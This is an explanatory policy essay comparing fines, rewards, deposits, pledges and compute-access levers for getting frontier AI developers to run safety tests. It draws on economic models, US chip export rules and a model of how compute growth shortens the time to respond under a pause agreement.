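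A reusable threat is also easier to abuse. In another of Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's examples, a criminal threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless its owner pays $90, then returns the next day with the same threat. The owner pays $180 to save a $100 painting. A government could similarly threaten a developer with a ban that would cost it $3 billion, and demand something worth $1 billion every year. After four years, the developer would have lost more by obeying than the ban would have cost it. A developer that expected this might leave at the start. Rewards limit this abuse because the government has to find new money for each demand.

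### When a reward is the better choice

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013) observe in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* that modern legal systems increasingly use rewards, even though the multiplication effect seems to favor penalties. They argue that rewards can be better in two cases.

In the first case, the lawmaker doesn't know what to expect of each person or company. Suppose a new kind of safety test would be worth $1.5 billion to the public. Running it would cost Developer A $1 billion and Developer B $2 billion, but the regulator can't tell which is which. Ideally, only A would run it. If the regulator offers a reward of $1.5 billion, A accepts, while B declines and is no worse off. An expected penalty of $1.5 billion would also lead only A to run the test, but B would lose $1.5 billion on average for not running a test that would cost it more than the test was worth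 to the public.

Many possible AI safety rules have this problem. A regulator that ordered developers to make their models impossible to misuse would not know whether any could do it, and might fine all of them. Three months of testing is different because any developer can do it, even if the cost varies. A regulator might also consider an untested frontier model unacceptable even if testing cost B $2 billion, and then it would have no reason to spare B.

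The second case is when a rule demands much more of some companies than of others. Suppose the government wants six extra months of tests from the one developer whose model is best at biology. A penalty could make the developer run them, but the developer would bear the whole cost while its rivals kept selling. A reward adjusted to the developer's circumstances could cover that cost. Adjusting the penalty in the same way wouldn't help, because a developer that complies never pays it.

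A regulator's mistakes can also favour rewards. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) compares the costs of carrying out threats and promises. If every developer complies and the regulator misjudges 5% of them, a reward scheme pays 95 rewards for every 100 developers, while a penalty scheme wrongly imposes five penalties. Penalties are then cheaper unless a dollar of penalty costs the public more than 19 times as much as a dollar of reward. If the regulator misjudges 20%, that threshold falls to four times. A fine is unlikely to reach even the lower threshold, since it mostly moves money from the developer to the public, but taking a model away from hospitals by mistake might.

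Rewards attract companies to an activity and penalties drive them away. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest cite the economist Donald Wittman's rule of thumb, which is to reward activities that benefit other people and penalize those that harm them. By that rule, a government should fine a developer for releasing an untested model and pay one that publishes a better way of testing.

Large fines are riskier when developers can leave. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2021) extends the standard model of law enforcement to cover companies that can opt out, regulators that make mistakes, and companies that differ in more than their cost of complying.

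Suppose a smaller developer would gain only $150 million by skipping its tests, and would earn $200 million more by complying than by leaving. The regulator fines 20% of violators and 5% of compliant developers. A fine of $1.2 billion would make this developer comply, because skipping the tests would raise its expected fine by $180 million. Mistaken fines would cost it $60 million on average if it complied, which is less than the $200 million it would lose by leaving, so it would still stay.

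The regulator then raises the fine to $6.7 billion to deter the invented developer, which has much more to gain. The smaller developer was already following the rule, but the risk of a mistaken fine now costs it about $333 million, so it leaves.

### When companies punish and reward each other

The technology race modelled by Han and colleagues gives another reason to be careful with penalties. In the model, competing companies punish or reward one another by slowing down or speeding up each other's work, rather than facing state fines or receiving subsidies. A company might punish an unsafe rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, and reward a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff.

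Two companies race to finish a technology that takes 100 rounds of safe work. A company that works safely moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost each round, while one that works unsafely moves at a higher speed, *s*, and avoids that cost. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units, and companies that finish together share it. An unsafe winner has probability *p<sub>r</sub>* of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

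The table uses *s* = 1.5 and shows the approximate prize money per round, leaving out each round's small costs and sales. A safe company gets none of the prize if its rival is unsafe.

| Chance of disaster | Each company's payoff if both are safe | Each company's payoff if both are unsafe | Payoff to an unsafe company with a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
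| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a 20% risk, both companies choose to be unsafe, and they do better that way. At 90%, both choose to be safe, which is also better for them. They face a dilemma at 60%, where they would earn more if both were safe, but either could gain by switching to unsafe work while the other stayed safe.

Two values of *p<sub>r</sub>* separate these regions. Below 1 − 1/*s*, or about 0.33 here, the extra speed outweighs the risk, and the companies do better if both are unsafe. Above that, they would do better if both were safe, but in the model they still tend towards unsafe work until *p<sub>r</sub>* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 0.78. At that point, safe and unsafe work would earn the same on average for a company that thought its rival equally likely to choose either.

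Han and colleagues then add companies that always work safely and punish unsafe rivals. After a rival's unsafe move, the punisher slows both the rival and itself. In the middle region, this usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do, and it can work even if the punisher loses as much speed as its rival. In the extreme case, the punishment stops both companies, so the unsafe one never reaches the prize, while safe companies that meet each other still do.

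A rewarding company slows itself down to speed up a safe rival. This helps safe companies displace unsafe ones only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If a reward speeds up the recipient by 3 units and slows the giver by 1.5, the upper boundary for companies that reward falls from about 0.78 to 0.44. But a safe company that accepts rewards and gives none always does better than one that gives them, so rewarding companies stay rare. Rewards still outperform punishments in one part of the middle region, where they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient by much more.

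Punishment can do harm when the risk is low. If a punisher gives up 0.3 units of speed to slow its unsafe rival by 1 unit, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. The punisher wins the prize, other companies copy it, and safe work spreads even though the companies would all earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards don't cause it, because companies that give rewards lose out to safe companies that don't, which in turn lose out to unsafe ones.

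Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that strong punishments may work better once the danger is clearly high. This doesn't carry over easily to frontier AI, because in the model a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. If it also hurt the public, unsafe work could be worse for society even at a 20% risk, and regulation that would be excessive in the model might be worthwhile. A government that is unsure of the risk also has to consider how bad and how reversible a disaster would be.

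The model is more useful for choosing the kind of penalty. Its results don't change if unsafe companies sometimes lose all their earnings from a round, because those earnings are tiny compared with the prize. The results depend on speed, and suspending a release delays the launch, so a suspension is closer to the model's punishment than a daily fine is.

### Pledges backed by sanctions

One way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only companies that have promised to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds this option to the race by letting each company offer to commit to safe work before starting. The commitment binds them only if both agree, and the rival or an outside institution then punishes a company that works unsafely. A company that refuses to commit can work unsafely without punishment.

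Not every unsafe company would refuse, because a company that offers to commit works safely only if its rival commits too. Refusing therefore no longer gives an unsafe company the chance to race against a safe one.

When the risk is low, most companies in the model openly refuse to commit and work unsafely. In the lower part of the middle region, most commit, work safely and punish those that cheat. At higher risks, most work safely without a commitment. In each region, these outcomes earn the companies the most. Compared with punishing all unsafe work, pledges reduce over-regulation at low risk and unsafe behaviour in much of the middle region.

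The sanction still has to be effective. When punishing a rival slows the punisher as much as the rival, some companies make the promise and then break it. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the punishment instead, although a weaker sanction prevents less unsafe work in the middle region.

The hypothetical developer and its rival could use this approach by signing a contract to wait three months before launching. Whichever launched early would have to make a large payment. The developer would then lose fewer customers by testing, because its rival would have to wait too. The two companies would probably need an exemption from competition law, like the one the draft amendment would give to coordinated delays. California already penalizes large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, but it requires them to publish one.

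Pledges may be less suitable when a disaster would hurt the public. A developer that wrongly thinks the risk is low can refuse to pledge, and its rivals may then drop their own tests. In the model, this response makes refusal unattractive, but in practice it could leave the public with several untested AI models instead of one. A government could legally require every developer to run the most important tests and use pledges to get more than that minimum.

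### Can a weak standard make AI less safe?

A penalty can also fail because it falls on the wrong company. Many businesses adapt a general-purpose model for their own products, and a law could put the safety duty on them instead of the developer. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak safety standard that applies only to these businesses can make the final product less safe.

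In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer first adds some safety, and then a business customer can add more. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies divide in a proportion fixed in advance. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. The table uses the revenue and cost figures from their example and assumes the companies split the revenue equally.

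| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by customer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and final product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the customer adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer has done. If the developer added nothing, the product's safety would be only 0.25 and the developer would lose revenue. But once the law requires the customer to reach 0.4, the developer can add nothing and the final product will still reach 0.4. Compared with having no rule, the developer makes slightly more profit, the customer bears the whole cost of safety, and the product is less safe. With these figures, any standard above 0.375 and below 0.5 has this effect.

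Well-chosen standards for both companies double the final safety and raise both companies' profits. The companies couldn't rely on an informal agreement to do the same. Once the developer had brought the product to 0.5, the customer could save money by adding only 0.25, cutting the developer's profit from 0.25 to 0.125. The standards make each company's promise believable, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

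Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also studies a developer that sells to other businesses, but finds no backfiring. According to Tsoy, the results differ because Laufer and colleagues use a simplified cost function and don't directly model competition among customers and bargaining over fees.

An important difference between the models is how customers respond when the developer does less on safety. In Tsoy's model, accidents cost customers money, so each customer has a level of safety it wants to reach and makes up the difference if the developer does less. A standard below that level changes nothing, because customers would meet it anyway. In the simple version of Laufer and colleagues' model, the customer makes up the difference only if the law requires it.

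The timing of the bargaining also differs. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before the developer invests in safety, so the developer keeps its share even if it leaves all the safety work to the customer. In Tsoy's, the developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If it has done little, its customers have higher costs and will pay it less.

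Which model fits better probably depends on the danger. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice may lose customers, so it has good reason to fix an AI model that the developer has neglected. It has much less reason to prevent the AI from helping someone make a biological weapon, and may not know how. Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it doesn't rule out backfiring for the dangers that frontier safety laws mainly target. Neither model uses data on how real companies respond to a standard.

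The three-month testing rule avoids this problem because it applies directly to the developer. A government that also wants to impose duties on business customers should keep the developer's duty. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the developer can lower overall safety only if it is so strict that the developer leaves the market.

Tsoy also compares penalties with subsidies. Unlike audits and fines, subsidies increase the companies' profits as well as safety, but the government has to pay for them. If customers invest in safety themselves, the subsidy should go to them, because this raises the overall level of safety. If they leave it all to the developer, the subsidy should go to the developer.

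A subsidy for the developer can also solve a coordination problem among its customers. They may all be willing to pay together for a safer model, but each negotiates its fee separately, so the developer doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. The government could recover part of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit. The comparison assumes perfect enforcement, though, so it probably overstates how reliable audits and fines would be for a regulator that penalizes only one violator in five.

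### When a fine becomes a price

People may also respond to a fine in ways that these models leave out. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four never introduced a fine.

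Late arrivals went up in the centres with the fine and eventually settled at about twice their earlier level. When the centres dropped the fine after about twelve weeks, parents didn't go back to arriving on time.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting before the fine, then come to see the extra time as something they could buy. Or they may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and inferred from the small fine that the consequences were mild.

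A fine may remove less guilt from a frontier developer than from a parent, because the developer has accountants and lawyers to compare the fine with the gain from an early launch. Its employees might still care, and an engineer who would refuse to release an untested model might find it harder to object if managers had already budgeted for the fine. The second explanation seems at least as relevant to companies. A developer that feared an unpredictable response from the government might be reassured to learn that California's maximum penalty is $1 million.

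The experiment covered a few centres in one city and a very small fine. It shows that a small fine can be worse than none, but gives no reason to think that a large one would encourage violations. Parents were also in the habit of being fairly punctual, while developers might have no habit of following a new AI rule that a fine could weaken. A regulator can reduce the danger by making clear that paying a fine doesn't buy permission to keep breaking the rule. It could require the developer to stop selling the model until the tests are complete, and increase the penalty for a second violation.

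### Combining a penalty and a reward

With a 20% chance of the maximum European fine, the hypothetical developer faces an expected penalty of $240 million and still gains $760 million by skipping its tests. The government could offset that remaining gain with a reward. If the developer has to prove that it ran the tests, and 90% of false claims fail, the reward has to be $760 million divided by 0.9, or about $844 million.

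With a reward of $844 million, a developer that runs the tests receives the full amount. A developer that skips them gains $1 billion, loses an average of $240 million to the fine, and still has a 10% chance of getting the reward, which adds about $84 million on average. That also comes to $844 million, so a slightly larger reward would make testing the better choice.

The fine reduces the reward the government has to offer, because the reward only has to cover the part of the developer's gain that the fine doesn't. The last column of the table shows the cost of paying five developers who each have the same gain.

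| Chance that a violator pays the fine | Expected penalty | Reward needed for each developer | Cost of rewarding five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1.11 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 20% | $240 million | $844 million | $4.2 billion |
| 50% | $600 million | $444 million | $2.2 billion |
| 83% | About $1 billion | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The government has to pay a reward for every launch, so raising the chance of a fine from 20% to 50% would save it $2 billion in rewards each time all five developers launched a model. It could spend a great deal on investigators and lawyers and still save money.

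Mistakes make the combination more expensive. If the regulator wrongly fines 5% of compliant developers and rejects 5% of honest claims, the reward has to rise from $844 million to about $965 million. Without these mistakes, requiring violators to return the reward if they are later caught would lower it to about $826 million, assuming the fine and the check on the claim catch violators independently.

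Because the developer can leave the market, the participation condition sets a minimum reward in the combined scheme. Suppose the developer would earn $600 million more by leaving than by complying without a reward. The $844 million reward is enough to keep it in the market. With a 50% chance of a fine, a $444 million reward would be enough to stop it from cheating, but not from leaving. To keep the developer, the regulator would have to offer at least $600 million, however good it became at catching violators.

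If the developer has no good alternative market, the government could replace the reward with a *deposit*. The developer would hand over $844 million before launch and get it back after proving that it had run the tests. The incentive to test would be the same, because a violator would still have only a 10% chance of receiving the money. The government would no longer pay for compliance, but an honest developer whose proof failed would lose its whole deposit. A deposit is in effect a penalty that the government collects in advance, so it could drive away a developer that the reward would have kept.

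The table gives a starting point for choosing between the two.

| Question | Rely more on penalties if | Rely more on rewards if |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the risk? | Breaking the rule could seriously harm the public | The danger is small, or the aim is extra safety work beyond the minimum |
| Does the regulator know what compliance costs? | Every developer can comply, and the regulator has a rough idea of the cost | Costs vary widely, or some developers may be unable to comply |
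| How large is the budget? | The government can't afford to pay every compliant developer | It has enough money, or access rewards that cost it little |
| How easily can developers leave? | Leaving would cost a developer more than complying | A developer could earn nearly as much, or more, elsewhere |

The answers can conflict. A serious risk may justify a penalty even though the developer could easily leave the market. The government should then find the smallest reward that would keep the developer in the market, and use the penalty to offset any remaining gain from cheating. If the government can't afford that reward, raising the penalty won't help, and it has to choose between weakening the rule and letting the developer leave.

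## Granting and withholding computing power

Frontier developers need a constant supply of computing power, or *compute*. A government that influences who gets chips and cloud services can reward developers that run their tests by granting them access, and penalize those that don't by withholding it. It can do this even if it can't afford a large cash reward.

Developers need compute to serve customers as well as to train models. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that OpenAI uses around 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year to answer about 2.5 billion requests a day, close to the number needed to train one of the largest models. A developer that lost its compute would therefore lose current sales and be unable to train its next model.

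Only a few companies make the most advanced chips or rent them out in large numbers, so a government can reach most of the supply by regulating those few. Large quantities are also hard to hide, because a regulator can compare chip purchases with electricity use and cloud bills. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt the largest training runs. It adds that a regulator can measure compute before a dangerous model exists, but can test a model's capabilities only once there is a model to test.

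### Fines, refusals and extra capacity

The simplest approach is to regulate compute use and enforce the rule with ordinary fines. Suppose a rule requires a licence for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the hypothetical developer would gain $1 billion by training without one. The calculation is the same as for skipped tests, but the violation is easier to detect. If counting chips and checking cloud bills raised the chance of paying a $1.2 billion fine to 85%, the expected penalty would be $1.02 billion, just enough to deter the developer.

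A government can also withhold chips or cloud service from a developer that breaks any rule, including a safety rule. If this delayed the developer's next model by six months, and each month of delay cost $317 million, as it does for the current model, the developer would lose $1.9 billion. The threat would deter the developer if the chance of losing access were above about 53%. Cutting off cloud service hurts the developer immediately, but it also hurts everyone who uses the developer's models. Blocking purchases of new chips spares those customers, but the developer may not feel the loss for a year.

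Al Ramiah and colleagues compare checking buyers before a sale to withholding tax from wages, and seizing chips after a violation to collecting unpaid tax later. Checking first is more reliable because the government doesn't have to recover anything from the violator.

Finally, a government can offer extra or cheaper compute to developers that comply. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. If the developer has to prove that it ran its tests, the reward needed is $1.11 billion, which would buy about 44,000 chips at that price. A developer would have to buy about 222,000 chips for a 20% discount to be worth as much. Giving compliant developers priority in the queue for chips might cost the government almost nothing.

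### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Developers can use cheap compute to improve safety or to beat their rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model this choice in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' total performance, so a developer with a performance of 3 against a rival's 1 has a 75% chance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

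The model has two equations:

Performance = B × (compute spent on performance)<sup>β</sup>

Safety = A × (compute spent on safety)<sup>α</sup> ÷ performance<sup>θ</sup>

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety is expressed as odds, so a safety level of 9 means the developer has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster.

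If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety level is multiplied by 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. The table shows the effect on a developer that starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, when α and β are both 0.5.

| θ | Safety level multiplied by | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 86.4% |

When θ is 2, the extra performance makes safety harder to achieve, and the extra safety spending is not enough to make up for it. In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their compute, but the threshold stays the same. If the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller.

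Nobody has measured θ for the risks that frontier safety laws target. One cited study found that language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they got larger. This is mildly encouraging, but a chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence about whether it could help cause a catastrophe.

A government could also subsidise just one developer. If it made that developer's compute almost free, the chance of a safe outcome in the model would approach 100%, because rivals could no longer compete and the favoured developer could concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can instead intensify the race and make a safe outcome less likely. The near-100% result also depends on the prize being fixed. If a more capable model were worth more even without competition, the developer would have a reason to keep spending on performance. A subsidy large enough to shut out rivals would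 also create a monopoly.

The effect of a moderate subsidy depends on who receives it. Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and the government can halve the price of compute for either. If θ is high, meaning that performance makes safety much harder, it is better to subsidize the stronger developer, because a longer lead eases the pressure on it to cut corners. If θ is very high, subsidizing neither is better still. If θ is low and any developer could cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the weaker one, which might otherwise neglect safety to keep up.

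Subsidising the more cautious developer isn't always right. The model supports helping a developer that thinks safety is expensive, when its rival thinks safety is very easy, only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. If developers differ in how much they think they would lose from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious one. Subsidising the cautious developer can push its rival to cut corners, while a cautious developer that falls behind will sacrifice less safety to catch up.

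The researchers found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of figures, and did not prove them mathematically. Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race, and the subsidy comes with no conditions. If the hypothetical developer received a discount only after running its tests, it would have a new reason to run them. But once it had the compute, it could use all of it to make its next AI system more powerful, so the warning from the race model would still apply.

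### Rewarding a developer for staying under a cap

Extra compute is a particularly awkward reward for obeying a limit on compute. Suppose a government caps training runs at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and gives 44,000 chips to every developer that stays below the cap. A developer that keeps obeying can't use the chips for a run above the cap, so the chips may be worth less to the developer than they cost the government.

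Chips granted as a reward also make the next violation more profitable. Suppose a run above the cap would bring in $1.4 billion but require $400 million of rented compute, for a gain of $1 billion. If the reward chips would otherwise stand idle, the developer can use them instead of renting, and its gain rises to $1.4 billion.

Money avoids some of this problem, because the developer could spend it on salaries or pay it out to shareholders instead of buying more chips. A refundable deposit would give the developer no extra money. Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit that an AI company would get back with interest if its model had caused no safety problems after a set period. A government could use the same idea for a compute cap, returning the deposit once an inspector had confirmed the size of the training run.

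Another option is to offer capacity for *inference*, which means running a finished model for customers. This would help the developer earn money without directly helping it train a larger model. But the two uses are hard to keep apart. A large training run needs many chips with fast connections between them, so Al Ramiah and colleagues propose hardware limits on those connections. They acknowledge that not all such changes to chips are ready to use. Developers can also use inference to generate training data for their next model, so even a perfect limit on connections would not fully separate the two uses. It may be easier for a cloud company to run the model itself and check what it is being used for.

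A government could also give developers tradable compute allowances. A developer that used less than its allowance could sell the rest to other developers, which would reward restraint without increasing the total amount of compute.

### How two developers would trade

Bornstein and Bedi propose a trading system for AI, but for different purposes. They want to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete. Their system would limit inference but not training, because they fear that a cap on all AI development would damage research.

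Each year, a public body would give every large AI company free allowances for the power it uses to serve customers. The number of allowances would be the company's computation multiplied by a benchmark for power per computation and by an adjustment, which the public body could use to reward clean energy, for example. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for using more power than their allowances covered. Bornstein and Bedi would give the allowances away because they worry about the participation condition: charging might drive companies abroad.

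Suppose Developers A and B each perform 100 units of computation a year, but A's systems use less power. Their average is 1 unit of power per unit of computation, and the public body sets the benchmark at 90% of that, with no further adjustment.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Power used per unit of computation | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Allowances received (100 × 0.9) | 90 | 90 |
| Allowances needed for 100 units of computation | 80 | 120 |
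| Spare or missing allowances | 10 spare | 30 missing |
| Computation possible after A sells 10 allowances to B | 100 | 83.3 |

If A earns $1 million from each extra unit of computation, a spare allowance is worth $1.25 million to it, because the power it permits is enough for 1.25 units. B earns $3 million per unit but can do only 0.83 units per allowance, so it would pay up to $2.5 million for one. At a price of $2 million, A makes $7.5 million more by selling its ten spare allowances than by using them, and B gains $5 million by buying them. Total power use falls from 200 units to 180. B also has a strong reason to make its systems more efficient, because at 1 unit of power per computation, its 100 allowances would cover all of its previous work.

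Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would do less computation under their system than without it, because each allowance it uses is one it can't sell. In their model, a company that pays *a* for each computation chooses to perform (k/a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup> of them, where k describes how quickly the benefits of more computation run out. With allowances that sell for *b* per computation, the number falls to (k/(a + b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>. If k and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 3, the company halves its computation.

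The proof treats the company's allowances as fixed, though. Under the proposed formula, a company that did more computation would receive more allowances, perhaps after a delay if the public body averaged earlier years. That would weaken the incentive to cut back, and total computation could keep growing.

The system would do little about catastrophic risk in its present form. A developer could train a dangerous model of any size and sell its spare allowances even if it had tested nothing. To adapt the idea, a government would have to limit training, fix the total in advance, and limit how many allowances any one developer could hold. Without that last limit, the most aggressive developer might buy enough for a single enormous run. If the government gave allowances only to developers that proved they had run their tests, the hypothetical developer's share would have to be worth about $1.11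 billion.

### From country caps to customer checks

The United States has come closest to making access to compute depend on good behaviour, though its aim was to keep advanced chips away from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and chip-making partners could buy advanced chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country had a cap, which a company could exceed if it earned *trusted-buyer status*, officially called validated end-user authorisation.

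The table gives the limits as CSIS describes them, converted into H100 chips.

| Buyer | Limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer in a middle-group country | 1,699 chips, not counted towards the country's cap | Notify the US government |
| All other buyers in a middle-group country without trusted status | 49,901 chips in total through 2027 | Obtain a licence |
| Company from a middle-group country with national trusted status | About 100,000 in total by the end of 2025, rising to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 the year after that | Meet strict security standards and show efforts to cut supply ties with China |
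| US company with universal trusted status | At least 50% of its compute in the United States, at least 75% in the United States and allied countries together, and at most 7% in any one middle-group country | Meet 19 requirements, including reports on installed chips, staff vetting and protection against model theft |

This access reward would have let a company in the middle group install, by the end of 2027, more than six times as many chips as its whole country could otherwise import. But the company might have had to replace Chinese network equipment first, and four government departments had to approve its application.

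The conditions also created an incentive the government probably didn't want. A model trained on controlled chips became subject to export controls unless its developer published it. CSIS warned that this gave countries in the middle group a reason to favour openly published models, which anyone can copy.

The rule was dropped before anyone could test whether trusted status would change companies' behaviour. In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency, formally withdrew most of it on 19 November 2026 and introduced a new rule the same day.

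The new rule focuses on who uses the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in other countries. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the existing limits. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

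About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers based in the United States if the supplier reports the sale. The United Arab Emirates now has its own licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The trusted-buyer programme for data centres has ended. A few buyers still get easier access, but companies no longer have a general way to earn it.

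The new rule puts pressure on data centres to check their customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about who owns its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The supplier then needs a licence, so the data centre risks losing its chips. Like a reward that requires proof, this puts the burden of proof on the data centre, which has the best information.

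The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre needs permission if it later starts using these chips for restricted customers. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

These threats may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. BIS now also claims that some past rental arrangements broke a 2023 rule. Penalizing companies for past deals they thought were legal can't deter those deals, but it might make companies more careful about the next loophole.

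The new rule applies the same way whether or not a developer tests its models. If the hypothetical developer were American, it could skip its three months of tests and still buy as many chips as before.

### Compute growth and the time to respond

Two rival countries might agree to pause AI development, with each prepared to restart if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how growing supplies of compute could undermine such an agreement even if both countries obeyed it at first.

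In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both stop. If the follower secretly continued, it would take 12 months to catch up, because at first about 81% of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader would therefore have 12 months to discover the violation and respond.

Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause has four times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. It catches up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.74. The time to respond has more than halved, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

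Discovering cheating sooner requires more monitoring. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating without being stopped and 1 from an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovering it in time reaches about 32%, because its average payoff then falls to 2.5. Reaching 32% within six months takes twice as much monitoring as reaching it within twelve. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, since that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

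| Months into the pause | Time for a secret programme to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Gain left after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement could last only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start. The countries could also extend it to 25.5 months by verifiably doing the same safety research during the pause, since that would make cooperation more valuable.

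In the model, rewarding each country with more chips for respecting the pause would make the time to respond shrink faster. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow the shrinking, and if compute stopped growing altogether, the catch-up time would stop shrinking. Protecting the leader's methods from being copied would also help. Halving how fast the follower learns from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months.

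The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a reliable date for planning a treaty. The example also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In the same model, a leader that restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first, even if the follower had cheated from the beginning. The monitoring is only just enough to make cheating unprofitable, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

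### How developers can escape the lever

A developer with a stockpile of chips can keep working for a while after a government cuts off its supply. If its rivals' compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a developer that started level with them will have half as much compute as they do after six months and a quarter after a year. That would badly damage its next model. But the hypothetical developer has already trained the model it wants to launch, so a ban on new chips would come too late to stop it from releasing that model early. To deter an early release, the government would have to make the ban long enough, and likely enough, that the developer feared for its next model.

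Smuggling and renting both make it harder to withhold computing power. Regulators lose track of smuggled chips after the first sale, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global chip registry and checks on where chips are after they have been sold. Renting can let somebody else use a chip that is still where the regulator expects it to be. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

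The new American rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent compute, but as written, it seems to let a company rent up to about 750 H100s' worth at each of several data centres, provided that the sites aren't linked. It would be difficult to train a frontier model that way, but much easier to serve customers with a finished one.

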